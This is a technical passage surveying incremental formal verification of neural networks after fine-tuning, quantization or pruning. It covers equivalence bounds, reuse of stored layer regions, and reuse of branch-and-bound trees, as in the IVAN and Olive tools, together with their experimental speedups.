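| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 287 |

On the problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically about 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks. The closest test to fine-tuning used digit classifiers with up to three layers of 1,024 neurons. The researchers removed 21% or 51% of the weights, then trained the networks further to recover their accuracy. Across 3,200 questions, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 484 cases and found counterexamples in 310. Without tracking differences, it proved equivalence in 106 and found counterexamples in 154. Tracking differences therefore still helped after further training, but about three quarters of the questions remained unsettled.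 Its advantage shrank as the weight differences or the number of layers grew.

Teuber and colleagues left out the 16-bit networks from the earlier experiments because none of the available equivalence tools fully accounts for floating-point rounding.

More recent work mostly compares one network's outputs on two similar inputs to verify a property called global robustness. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts VeryDiff's method to this problem. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split cases by whether a neuron's value rises or falls between the two inputs, rather than by whether the neuron is active. This solved more of their 817 problems than splitting on single neurons did. The same split could help compare an original network with an updated one, but they didn't test this. *Verify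 Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of a large model in different software frameworks, so it checks the code rather than a change in weights.

### Why it is hard to prove that the class stays the same

Tracking differences doesn't help prove top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues found that it made VeryDiff slower and slightly reduced the number of proofs, from 895 to 885 on one set of digit problems and from 1,433 to 1,401 on another.

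Suppose the original network chooses class A over class B, and the verifier has proved that the update narrows the gap between their scores by at most 0.2. If A was ahead by 1, it stays ahead. But top-1 equivalence must also hold for inputs where A was ahead by only 0.01, and the bound allows B to overtake A on those inputs. The difference bound alone therefore can't prove top-1 equivalence unless it shows that the gap never narrows. On a region that includes the boundary between two classes, top-1 equivalence is also likely to be false, since almost any update moves that boundary slightly.

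If the old guarantee was local robustness, the original network assigns the same class, say A, to every input in the region. Top-1 equivalence on that region then means that the updated network also assigns A to every input, which is the property the verifier would have to prove without the old network. The saving comes from the old margin, which top-1 equivalence does not use.

Teuber and colleagues restore a margin by considering only inputs on which the original network is confident. Classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^z for each score z by the sum over all classes. Suppose class A has probability at least δ, where δ is at least 0.5:

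- The other classes together have probability at most 1 − δ, so each one does too.
- The ratio of A's probability to B's is therefore at least δ/(1 − δ).
- That ratio equals e raised to the gap between their scores, so the gap is at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.9, the gap is at least ln 9, about 2.2. If the update narrows the gap by less than that, the class stays the same, as in the margin rule above. VeryDiff checks this condition with linear programs that also use the output ranges of both networks. With δ = 0.5, the guaranteed gap is 0, so the difficulty returns.

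In tests on small networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved this kind of equivalence after pruning and further training in 77 of 1,600 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. It found counterexamples in 1,427 cases. Many failures were to be expected because pruning had badly damaged some of the networks, reducing one's accuracy from 75% to 37%. Under this definition, an updated network must also repeat the original's confident mistakes to count as equivalent.

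### When the update is meant to change the output

The main objection to proving equivalence is that developers usually fine-tune a network to change its behavior. A successful update may therefore make the old and new networks no longer equivalent, and a proof of equivalence over the whole input space would show that the update had done little.

The verifier needs to bound the difference only on the region that the old guarantee covers. For the ACAS Xu network that failed the eighth property, for example, a verifier could keep the guarantees for the third and fourth properties by bounding the change only on those two properties' input regions. Retraining could change the network freely wherever the eighth property requires a correction. Even inside the regions for the third and fourth properties, the relevant scores can move by any amount in the safe direction.

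This works only if the correction has little effect on the protected regions. The network uses the same weights for all inputs, so a change made for one region can alter the output in another. If the difference in a protected region exceeds the margin, the property may still hold, but the verifier has to check it directly on the updated network.

Verifying the original property directly on the new network may also be faster from the start. The speedups above compare different ways to prove equivalence, and none of these experiments measured the time saved over verifying the property again. That verification took the best tools in the 2026 competition under two minutes per ACAS Xu problem. Proving equivalence is more useful when many properties share an input region, because one bound on the difference between the networks can carry over every property that holds with a large enough margin.

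Repeated updates also use up the margin. In the running example, the old bound of 1 became 1.38, only 0.12 below the limit of 1.5. If the next round of fine-tuning also produces a difference bound of 0.38, the margin rule will fail, even though the updated network's output never exceeds 1.1. The verifier would first have to compute a tighter bound for the updated network itself.

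## Which intermediate bounds remain usable after a weight change?

Bounds on every layer before the first changed weight still hold after an update, because those layers compute the same values as before. Bounds on later layers may now be false, but the verifier can check them one layer at a time. Cheng and Yan showed that if every stored region passes its check, the property holds for the updated network, so the verifier doesn't have to analyze the network as a whole.

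### When the early layers are frozen

If fine-tuning leaves the early layers frozen and the input region stays the same, the verifier only has to recompute bounds from the first changed layer onwards. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) uses the same fact to simplify a network layer by layer, working from back to front so that each change leaves the bounds on all earlier layers intact.

In the running example, the original network is h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), o = h1 + h2, and the property is that o is at most 1.5 for x in [−1, 1]. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the last layer, to o = h1 + 1.2 h2. The old proof split the input range at 0 and stored h1 = 0 and h2 in [0, 1] for the left half, and h1 in [0, 1] and h2 = 0 for the right half. Those ranges still hold, so the verifier only needs to recompute the output, which is at most 1.2 on the left and 1 on the right. The last-layer rule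 from Ugare and colleagues would avoid even this step here.

Some verifiers also tighten inner bounds by assuming that the property fails and working backwards from the output. Those bounds depend on the later layers, so freezing the early layers doesn't keep them valid. In the original network, o can exceed 1.5 only if h1 is above 0.5, since h2 is at most 1. After the change, h1 only has to be above 0.3. A verifier that kept the old bound might miss a real violation.

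### Checking one layer at a time

For updates that change any or all of the layers, Cheng and Yan start from a proof that stored a region for each inner layer, containing every value the layer can produce. Call these regions S₁ to Sₙ₋₁ in a network with n layers. The property still holds if the updated layers pass these checks:

- The first layer maps every allowed input into S₁.
- Each middle layer maps the whole region before it into the region after it, so layer 2 maps S₁ into S₂, and so on.
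- The last layer maps every point in Sₙ₋₁ to a safe output.

The first layer maps every allowed input into S₁, the second maps S₁ into S₂, and so on through the last layer, whose outputs are all safe.

Each check involves a single layer, so a developer can run them all in parallel and wait only as long as the slowest one takes. In an ACAS Xu network, a check on one hidden layer involves 50 ReLU neurons instead of 300, which reduces the possible activation patterns from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰.

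The stored regions work like method specifications in Dafny. A layer can change as long as it still maps one region into the next. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same principle for whole systems. If an updated neural component still satisfies its contracts with the other components, the developer may not have to verify the complete system again.

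If the verifier runs all the checks on the updated weights, it takes only the regions from the old proof, so a bug in the old verifier can't make the new result wrong. Such a bug could affect the result if the verifier skips the checks on frozen layers, because it then relies on the old proof for those layers.

Some stored ranges are unsuitable for separate checks. Linear relaxation proved the property for the original network without splitting, but if the verifier stores only the resulting range of [0, 1] for each neuron, those ranges allow the last layer's output to reach 2, so the check fails even though no weight has changed. To be reusable, the proof record must include the relaxation's sloping lines or separate ranges for each half of the input.

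### How much slack to store

In the fully fine-tuned network, h1 = ReLU(1.1x), h2 = ReLU(−0.9x), and o = h1 + 1.2 h2. On each half of the input range, one neuron is zero, and the proof record stores an upper limit for the other. The table shows the results for three limits, all valid for the original network.

| Stored limit | Largest value from the updated first layer | Largest output from the stored regions | Result |
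|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Fails, because 1.1 is above the stored limit |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 | Proves the property |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 | Fails, because 1.8 is above 1.5 |

The old proof could have stored any limit on h1 from 1 to 1.5. A limit of 1 allows no increase in h1, while a limit of 1.5 allows no increase in the output weights. For this update, any limit from 1.1 to 1.25 works.

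The layers share the slack. With a stored limit of B, the first-layer weights can grow from 1 to B and the output weights from 1 to 1.5/B. Setting B to √1.5, about 1.22, lets both grow by 22%, which is sensible if nobody knows which layer will change more. Each layer gets less slack in a deeper network. If 20 layers divided the same factor of 1.5 equally, the weights in each could grow by only about 2%.

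A developer who expects to fine-tune a network should therefore have the verifier widen the regions before storing them, but only moderately. Widening a region can make more neurons unstable, and Das and colleagues warn that the resulting loss of precision grows from layer to layer.

Some stored bounds can be loosened safely because the property doesn't depend on them. Pham and Sun found an example in an ACAS Xu network that must never give the first advisory the highest score (their networks choose the highest score rather than the lowest). The old proof showed that the first score was at most 1.7532 and the third at least 2.0411, which is enough to establish the property. It also stored a lower limit for the first score and an upper limit for the third, neither of which is needed. After retraining, the range computed for the first score was 6.11 wide and the stored range only 5.10, so no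 change to that neuron's bias could make it fit. Pham and Sun used Craig interpolation, a technique from logic for finding a weaker statement that still implies the property, to identify the two unneeded limits. They doubled both, and could then restore the property by adjusting two biases.

Slack is also useful when the weights stay the same but the inputs drift. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) describes a neural network that steers a quadrotor to a set altitude. Near the end of the flight, when the quadrotor has almost stopped, the verifier slightly enlarges the set of states the quadrotor could be in and builds a smaller network that is valid for the enlarged set. The verifier can reuse this network at later time steps as long as the states stay inside that set.

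### When a stored region no longer fits

The property may still hold when a check fails. If one region is too small, Cheng and Yan replace it with a larger one and propagate that through the following layers until the result fits inside an old region. The checks that already passed cover the rest of the network. With the tight record in the running example, the verifier raises the limit on h1 from 1 to 1.1, recomputes the output for the right half, and finds that it is at most 1.1. Tight records are therefore still useful, but they need this repair more often.

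If the enlarged region never fits inside an old one and reaches unsafe outputs, the verifier must check whether any input can produce the added values. In the worst case, the region extends beyond the old one from the first layer onward, and the verifier may have to redo the entire proof.

The verifier can also check several layers together as a block. For a six-layer network, it might keep only S₂ and S₄, which gives three checks of two layers each. Values at layers 1, 3 and 5 can then leave their old regions without invalidating the proof. Larger blocks take longer to check, but they let a precise solver use correlations between neurons that single-layer checks ignore.

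### Network abstractions

Cheng and Yan also consider proofs that use a network abstraction, a simpler network whose outputs on the input region include every output of the original. If all the simpler network's outputs are safe, so are the original's. The guarantee also holds for the updated network if the same abstraction covers it.

In the running example, 0.6x + 0.6 is such an abstraction and needs no ReLU. On [−1, 1] it takes every value from 0 to 1.2, which covers the output ranges of both the original network (0 to 1) and the updated one (0 to 1.1). But the abstraction is unnecessary if the updated network's output range is already known, so a useful method has to establish coverage some other way, such as by comparing weights.

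*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* gives an example of a coverage proof based on weights. The abstraction removes some neurons and adds the interval of values they could have contributed to the next layer. But it copies the remaining weights exactly, so it would no longer match the network if fine-tuning changed those weights. To remain usable after fine-tuning, an abstraction of this kind would also need to allow for some change in the weights it keeps.

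### When the input region grows instead

Reuse is easier if the weights stay the same and only the input region grows, for example when a car's camera records scenes outside the verified range. The old proof shows that every point in S₂ leads to a safe output, so the verifier only has to show that the first two layers map the larger input region into S₂. If they don't, it can continue layer by layer until the values fit inside a later stored region. Cheng and Yan use two layers because range estimates often become loose by then, so an exact solver may find tighter ones. They used this approach for the neuron whose estimated bound rose from 12 to 12.4 although its true maximum was 6.2. The same shortcut works for fine-tuning that changes only the early layers, since the old proof still covers the unchanged layers after them.

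When the input region grows but the weights stay the same, the verifier can also reuse a Lipschitz constant, a number ℓ such that the output never changes by more than ℓ times the change in the input. In Cheng and Yan's example, ℓ is 100 and every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, so the output can move by at most 2. The old outputs lay between 1 and 8, so the new ones lie between −1 and 10, within the permitted range of −10 to 10. This doesn't work after a weight change, because the constant was computed for the old network. In the running example, the weight change raises the smallest valid constant from 1 to 1.1.

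*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that mixed-integer programming solvers also treat a wider input region differently from new weights. Widening the input region changes only the constants in the constraints, and the solver can adjust its old bounds with a formula. New weights change the coefficients. The solver can then keep the structure of its search tree, but its old bounds and cuts (extra constraints it derived to speed up the search) may be false.

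### Savings in experiments

Cheng and Yan tested their stored regions on a one-tenth-scale model car that followed a track using a camera. Its network turned each 224 × 224 image into a number giving the next point to steer towards. They made four more networks, each fine-tuned from the one before, with the convolutional layers (the early layers that process the image) frozen. They verified only the layers after those, because existing tools couldn't handle the full network. The table gives the verification time as a percentage of the original time.

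| What changed | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger input region | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| Fine-tuned weights | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

For fine-tuned weights, they split each network into two parts and counted only the slower check, assuming both run in parallel. On a single machine, the total could be up to twice as high, which would be 75% in the first case. They attribute the small saving in that case to the first network already being quick to verify. The property still held in every case, so the experiment doesn't show how long the method takes when an update breaks it.

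The guarantee also doesn't cover every possible image. Cheng and Yan recorded the smallest and largest values that the convolutional layers produced on their data, added a buffer, and verified the remaining layers for all values in the resulting range. While the car drove, a monitor detected images that produced values outside that range, and each one enlarged the region to be verified next time.

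Online verification checks a system while it is running, as its network or the property it must satisfy keeps changing. Each problem resembles the one before, so one framework reuses earlier work in three ways. Branch management avoids repeating earlier case splits; in the running example, it would start with the split at 0. Perturbation tolerance identifies changes small enough that the old result still holds. Incremental computation reuses earlier results, such as the bounds on frozen layers. Together these methods made verification up to 100 times as fast. That figure is a maximum, and the framework handles changing properties as well as changing weights, so it is not a good estimate of the typical saving after fine-tuning.

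More recent results are mixed. Bosman and colleagues reused a solver's earlier work on small handwritten-digit classifiers. When only the input region's size changed and the property held both times, the average time on one network fell from 538 to 16 seconds. When they reused work from a different network, the average fell from 978 to 350 seconds, but 43 of the 133 problems took longer. Most of the average saving came from problems that had previously reached the one-hour limit. The paired networks were different classifiers, not an original and its fine-tuned copy. The solver was also general-purpose, so the savings might be quite different in a leading verifier.

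In *Improved Incremental Verification for Neural Networks*, Tang (2024) reused information from the old bounding steps as well as the old case splits. This method verified image classifiers altered by changes such as quantization or repair up to 7.71 times as fast as the tool from Ugare and colleagues, which reuses only the splits.

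## Can the old branch-and-bound tree speed up the new proof?

The old tree usually helps when the weight change is small and the original proof needed many case splits. IVAN, the tool that Tang improved on, saves the search tree from the original network's proof and starts the updated network's proof from it. Ugare and colleagues designed IVAN to work with any verifier based on branch and bound. On quantized image classifiers, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting over, but after larger weight changes the old tree often made verification slower.

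### Why the old case splits still cover every input

The bounds stored in a search tree were computed for the original weights and may be false for the updated network. The splits remain valid because they only divide the problem into cases, such as "h1 is active" and "h1 is inactive", which together cover every input whatever the weights are.

Ugare and colleagues prove by induction that this holds for a whole tree:

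- A tree with no splits has one leaf, which is the original problem.
- Splitting a leaf replaces it with two cases that cover the same inputs.
- The leaves therefore cover the whole input region, however many splits the tree contains.

If the verifier recomputes the bounds for every leaf with the updated weights, and every leaf passes, the property holds for the updated network. The proof doesn't rely on any number from the old run.

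An update can move inputs from one case to the other, as raising the biases did in the running example, but every input still belongs to a case.

When a leaf's new bound is too loose, the verifier splits that leaf further, as in ordinary branch and bound. IVAN is therefore complete if its underlying verifier is complete. An unsuitable tree can waste time but can't lead to a false proof. The same is true of unsuitable saved predicates in precision reuse for programs.

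The updated network must have the same architecture, because neuron splits refer to neurons by position. If the network were retrained from new random weights, the old splits would still cover every input but would be no better than arbitrary ones.

Before IVAN, *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) had already proposed starting from the previous splits after a weight change, using the branch management described earlier. Ugare and colleagues describe that work as limited to incomplete verification of fairly small networks.

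### Starting from the leaves

The simplest technique in IVAN, called reuse, bounds all the old leaves first. For the fine-tuned network in the running example, it skips the full range and bounds only the two halves, so two calls were enough instead of the original three.

Reusing the tree saves calls by skipping the internal nodes, which are cases that the first run tried and failed to settle. Each split turns one leaf into two, so a tree with L leaves has L − 1 internal nodes. Building the same tree again takes 2L − 1 calls, while reusing it takes L. The saving is always less than half the calls, but approaches half for large trees.

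Reuse can also require more calls than a fresh run. Suppose the update had instead produced h1 = ReLU(0.7x), h2 = ReLU(−0.7x), o = h1 + h2. The interval bound on the full range would be 1.4, so a fresh run would finish in one call, while reusing the old tree would still take two.

In general, the number of calls depends on the size of the tree at the start and at the end:

calls = nodes in final tree + (1 − nodes in starting tree) / 2

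A verifier can save calls by starting with a larger tree or by finishing with a smaller one. These aims conflict because the final tree contains the starting tree. IVAN combines two techniques, one for each aim.

### Ranking the splits by how well they worked

Ugare and colleagues illustrate the techniques on a network with four ReLU neurons and two inputs between 0 and 1. The property to prove is that the output is never below −14. Verifying the updated network from scratch builds the same nine-node tree as the original proof.

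| Method | Starting tree | Bounding calls | New splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting over | 1 node | 9 | 4 |
| Reuse | Old tree, 9 nodes | 5 | 0 |
| Reordering | 1 node | 5 | 2 |
| Full method | Pruned old tree, 5 nodes | 3 | 0 |

Reordering builds a new tree but tries to choose better splits. To pick the next neuron to split, a verifier normally uses a heuristic, a formula that estimates how much each split would help. These estimates are often poor, but the old run shows how much each split actually helped.

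To measure this, IVAN writes the property as C·y ≥ 0, where y is the output and C gives the weight of each output in the property. LB is the lower bound that the verifier computes for C·y in a given case, so an LB of 0 or more proves that case. The score of a split is

improvement = min(LB of one child − LB of parent, LB of other child − LB of parent)

The formula takes the smaller gain because the verifier has to prove both children. In the running example, the property becomes 1.5 − o ≥ 0. LB was −0.5 on the full range and 0.5 on each half, so the split at 0 has an improvement of 1. The earlier naive split on h1 leaves LB at −0.5 when h1 is active, so its improvement is 0 even though the verifier proves the other case.

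The old run may have split the same neuron r at several nodes, so IVAN averages its improvements over those nodes. This average, H_obs(r), is then blended with the verifier's usual estimate H(n, r) of the benefit of splitting neuron r at node n:

new score = α · H(n, r) + (1 − α) · (H_obs(r) − θ)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the usual estimate gets. A split counts as worthwhile if its improvement exceeds the threshold θ.

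For example, let α be 0.25 and θ be 0.01. One neuron has a usual estimate of 0.4, and splitting it improved the bound by 2 at one node and by 0 at another, an average of 1. Its new score is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × (1 − 0.01), or about 0.84. Another neuron has a higher usual estimate, 0.6, but splitting it never improved the bound. Its new score is 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.01, or about 0.14, so the verifier now ranks the first neuron higher.

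### Pruning the poor splits

Reuse and reordering don't combine easily. The old tree already contains its splits, so a better heuristic has little left to choose. IVAN gets around this by removing the poor splits from the old tree before reusing it. Working down from the root, it treats each split as follows:

- If the improvement is above θ, IVAN copies the split into the new tree.
- Otherwise, it leaves the split out. It keeps the part of the tree below the child whose bound is closer to the parent's, and discards the part below the other child.

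The old run made the kept splits for only one state of r1, for example inactive, but they now have to apply to both. Each remaining split keeps both its branches, so the new leaves still cover every input, but they may not be small enough to prove. IVAN keeps the child with the closer bound because that case is more like the undivided problem, so the same later splits are more likely to work.

In the four-neuron example, the split on r1 at the root had helped little. Removing it also removes one of the two subtrees, so the tree shrinks to five nodes, three of which are leaves. All three pass on the updated network. If one had failed, IVAN would have split it further, using the blended heuristic to choose the neuron.

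### When the old tree is certain to work

The last-layer rule mentioned earlier comes from a theorem by Ugare and colleagues about plain reuse. Let E be the matrix of changes to the last layer's weights, with all other layers unchanged. The old tree gives the same outcome for both networks, either proving the property for both or for neither, if

‖E‖ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η)

- ‖E‖ is the Frobenius norm of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes.
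- LB is now the lowest bound on C·y over all the leaves. If it is positive, it is the proved margin.
- ‖C‖ is the length of the vector C.
- η is the greatest length that the vector entering the last layer can have, according to the verifier's bounds.

The proof compares the outputs of the two networks:

- The earlier layers haven't changed, so the same vectors z can enter the last layer, and each has length at most η.
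- The change adds Ez to the output. The length of Ez is at most ‖E‖ · η.
- C·y therefore changes by at most ‖C‖ · ‖E‖ · η, which the condition keeps within |LB|.
- If LB was positive, C·y can't fall below 0, so the tree still proves the property.
- If LB was negative, the point with the lowest C·y can't rise above 0, so the tree still fails.

If a ReLU follows the last layer, the argument needs an extra step, which the paper handles case by case for one particular relaxation.

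The last step in the proof requires the change to be strictly smaller than the limit, but the published theorem does not account for a change equal to it. In the running example without any splits, the bounds allow h1 = h2 = 1, so LB is −0.5, η is √2 and the limit is 0.5/√2, about 0.354. Lowering both output weights from 1 to 0.75 is a change of exactly that size. It reduces the upper bound on o to 1.5, so a tree with no splits now proves the property, although it failed before.

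The result for trees that fail shows when a fresh run can't take a shortcut. If the change to the output weights is smaller than 0.354, one call on the full range is still not enough, so a fresh run takes three calls and reuse takes two. More generally, if the change is below the limit for every partial tree that the first run tried, a fresh run with the same heuristic has to rebuild the whole tree.

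The theorem doesn't cover changes in earlier layers, reordering, or pruning. Ugare and colleagues leave a bound for the full method to future work.

### Results on quantized networks

The main experiments used five image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons, two trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and three on CIFAR-10. Ugare and colleagues rounded each network's weights to 16 bits and to 8 bits, then verified the local robustness of the rounded versions. The baseline was the same kind of branch-and-bound verifier without the old tree. The table shows the baseline's total time divided by IVAN's, for the problems the baseline solved within the time limit. A figure below 1 means the old information made verification slower.

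| Network | 16-bit, reuse | 16-bit, reordering | 16-bit, full | 8-bit, reuse | 8-bit, reordering | 8-bit, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.62 | 2.15 | 3.09 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.52 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
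| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more than rounding to 16 bits, and on some networks it roughly halved the benefit of the full method. The full method's geometric mean speedup was 2.9 for 16 bits and 1.6 for 8 bits. Plain reuse barely helped for 8 bits, with a mean speedup of 1.05. Reordering did better than plain reuse in nine of the ten comparisons, so knowing which splits worked usually helped more than keeping the tree.

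One of the reuse figures, 2.51, is higher than the theoretical maximum of 2. That maximum assumes that every call takes the same time and that a fresh run would rebuild the same tree, but neither is guaranteed. The published average of 2.4 is slightly higher than the geometric mean of the ten full-method figures, which is about 2.2.

Most of the time saved came from a few hard problems. The experiments covered 768 pairings of a rounded network with a property. Among the pairings the baseline solved, 596 had an old tree of at most five nodes, so there was little time to save. The largest speedup was 43 times, on the fully connected MNIST network with 16-bit weights. Pruning cut the old tree from 345 nodes to 28, leaving 14 leaves to bound, and the time fell from 75.54 seconds to 1.73.

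That problem took about 42% of the baseline's total time on that network. Without it, the network's overall speedup would be about 2.7 rather than 4.4. A developer should therefore expect almost no benefit if all the properties are easy to verify, but a single very hard property could justify saving the trees. IVAN solved every problem that the baseline solved, plus 13 on which the baseline ran out of time.

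The results were better for ACAS Xu, where the verifier splits the input ranges instead of the neurons. The geometric mean speedup was 3.8. In total time, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast for 16-bit weights and 3.1 times as fast for 8-bit weights. These properties need large trees, with an average of about 285 nodes for the 16-bit networks, so reusing the old tree could avoid more work.

Ugare and colleagues chose α and θ with an automatic tuning program, and a poor choice can reduce the benefit. On the fully connected MNIST network with 16-bit weights, reordering alone gave no speedup when θ was 0. The full method was less sensitive to θ and still gave a speedup of about 2.5x.

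### How large a change the old tree can tolerate

Ugare and colleagues stress-tested IVAN in the experiment with random weight changes described earlier. For each network and each size of change, they verified 100 properties and averaged the speedup.

| Network | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
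| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 5%, IVAN verified three of the networks at most 9% faster than a fresh run. The convolutional MNIST network had gained the most at 2%, but at 5% verifying it took about 1.75 times as long as a fresh run. As the update grows, the best tree for the updated network looks less like the old one, and IVAN spends time on splits that no longer help.

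The results only partly support the researchers' view that even the 2% change is larger than most practical updates. If 8-bit rounding were clearly the milder change, the old tree should give a larger speedup after it than after the 2% change, but for two of the five networks the speedup was smaller. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may average their results differently.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested IVAN independently in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (2025), as a comparison for their own tool, Olive, which first searches the parts of the old tree likely to contain counterexamples. They made 15 updated networks by pruning or 8-bit quantization and chose properties whose original proofs had produced large trees, mostly of 100 to 500 nodes. On 1,445 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, IVAN's average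 speedup over ordinary branch and bound ranged from 1.59 to 3.59 across the 15 networks. This is close to the original results, even though the new test left out the easy problems.

Zhang and colleagues also pruned two CIFAR-10 classifiers by increasing amounts. The table gives IVAN's average speedup.

| Share of weights removed | Base network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.70 | 1.79 |
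| 1% | 1.73 | 1.78 |
| 3% | 1.69 | 1.84 |
| 7% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 12% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The speedup hardly changed when the network lost up to 3% of its weights, but at 7% IVAN took about 14 times as long as a fresh run on the base network, and at 12% about 50 times as long. The limit varies between networks, since the old tree still sped up verification for two smaller MNIST networks after they lost 7% or 12% of their weights.

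Zhang and colleagues attribute these large slowdowns to an old tree that no longer gives useful guidance, but that may not fully explain them. Heavy pruning might also have made many of the problems easy, for instance by creating counterexamples that a fresh run finds almost immediately, while IVAN would still start with dozens or hundreds of old leaves. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

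They leave for future work a systematic way to judge whether two networks are similar enough for the old tree to help. Until one exists, a developer with spare processors can run IVAN and a fresh search at the same time and stop when either finishes. This uses up to twice the computing, but it prevents a bad tree from making the result take 50 times as long.

### Fine-tuning remains untested

Ugare and colleagues list fine-tuning among the updates IVAN is meant for, but they tested only quantization and random changes. *Toward Continuous Verification of DNNs* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) again gives fine-tuning as a motivation, but it summarises the earlier work and adds no experiment. The independent test used only pruning and quantization. Tang's later experiments included repaired networks, which are closer to fine-tuned ones.

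The quantization results may not hold for fine-tuning, which may change the network's behaviour most on the inputs that a property covers. However, a short round of fine-tuning with a low learning rate could change the weights less than 8-bit rounding does. A useful experiment would be to save a network's tree, fine-tune the network in stages and measure the speedup from reusing the tree at each stage, since the pruning results suggest that the benefit can disappear suddenly.

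### Comparison with current verifiers

The reported speedups are relative to fairly slow baselines. For the image classifiers, Ugare and colleagues computed each bound by linear programming on a 64-core processor. On five of the harder problems for the fully connected MNIST network, which has only 512 neurons, the baseline made 401 bounding calls in 130.6 seconds, or about a third of a second per call.

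Leading verifiers now use graphics processors (GPUs) to compute bounds. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues let each team choose between equally priced machines with and without a GPU, and the top eight tools all ran on GPU machines. A current verifier that starts the proof from scratch could therefore be faster than the 2023 version of IVAN, even when IVAN reuses a good tree from the old proof.

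Zhang and colleagues compared IVAN with α,β-CROWN, the winner of that competition, and IVAN had the higher average speedup on 14 of the 15 updated networks. But they list 60 virtual processors and no GPU for their test machine, and α,β-CROWN was barely faster than ordinary branch and bound on most of the networks. The comparison therefore probably understates how fast α,β-CROWN is on suitable hardware.

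Tree reuse could also speed up a GPU verifier, though perhaps by a different amount than on a CPU. A GPU can bound many cases at once, so the number of rounds may matter more than the number of cases. A fresh search has to bound each case before splitting it, which takes at least one round for every level of the tree. With reuse, the verifier could bound all the old leaves in the first round if they fit in memory. Testing IVAN's techniques in a GPU verifier would show how much the saving differs.

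Modern verifiers have begun to adopt related ideas, mainly for repeated questions about a single network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) looks for the pixels that can change without altering an image's classification. This requires many similar robustness checks on the same network, and the paper's tool, FaVeX, reuses branches from one check in the next. FaVeX builds on an implementation of α,β-CROWN and handles networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU neurons. But the weights never change, so the results don't show how well old branches work after an update. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) adds another form of reuse to branch and bound, storing learned conflicts instead of the tree.

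Reuse between an original network and its updated version is still mostly a research topic. The competition report's description of α,β-CROWN covers bounding and splitting methods but not reuse of earlier proofs. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls incremental verification an emerging technique and treats combining it with methods that verify from scratch as an open question. A project at POSTECH, a South Korean university, aims to let leading verifiers reuse earlier results with few changes to their code. In October 2025, POSTECH's *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification* still listed central parts of the method as work in progress.

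## Can the old search help find counterexamples or rule out cases?

The old search can help with both, but only the first use is safe without further checks. The old search can suggest where a counterexample is likely to be, and following that hint is safe after any weight change because a wrong hint only wastes time. The old search also ruled out certain cases, but those results were proved only for the old weights, so a verifier that relies on one without rechecking it may "prove" a false property. IVAN uses the old splits only as hints, since it recomputes the bound for every case.

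### Searching the most suspicious cases first

A verifier can stop as soon as it finds one real counterexample. If an update has broken the property, examining the old leaves in a good order can therefore save a lot of time. Olive, the tool from Zhang and colleagues, ranks the leaves by two numbers recorded in the old tree:

- Depth is the number of neurons that the verifier had to fix as active or inactive to reach the leaf. The bounds are more exact in a deep case, so an apparent counterexample there is more likely to be real.
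- The old bound shows how close the case came to violating the property. A lower bound makes a violation more likely.

The two numbers can rank cases differently. Olive's greedy variant takes the deepest case first and uses the bound only to break ties. If it splits a leaf, it continues with the new, deeper cases before returning to the other leaves.

In one small example, the old tree has four leaves of equal depth, with bounds of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, and the updated network violates the property. A fresh search needs six bounding calls to find a counterexample, and IVAN needs three. The greedy variant starts with the leaf whose bound was 0.5 and finds a counterexample on the first call. But starting with that leaf is a poor choice for a second updated network, where the greedy variant needs six calls.

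The balanced variant needs only four calls on that second network, because it also tries leaves that look less promising. It treats the leaves like slot machines with unknown payouts, a standard problem in statistics, and repeatedly picks the leaf with the highest value of

reward + c × √(2 ln N / n)

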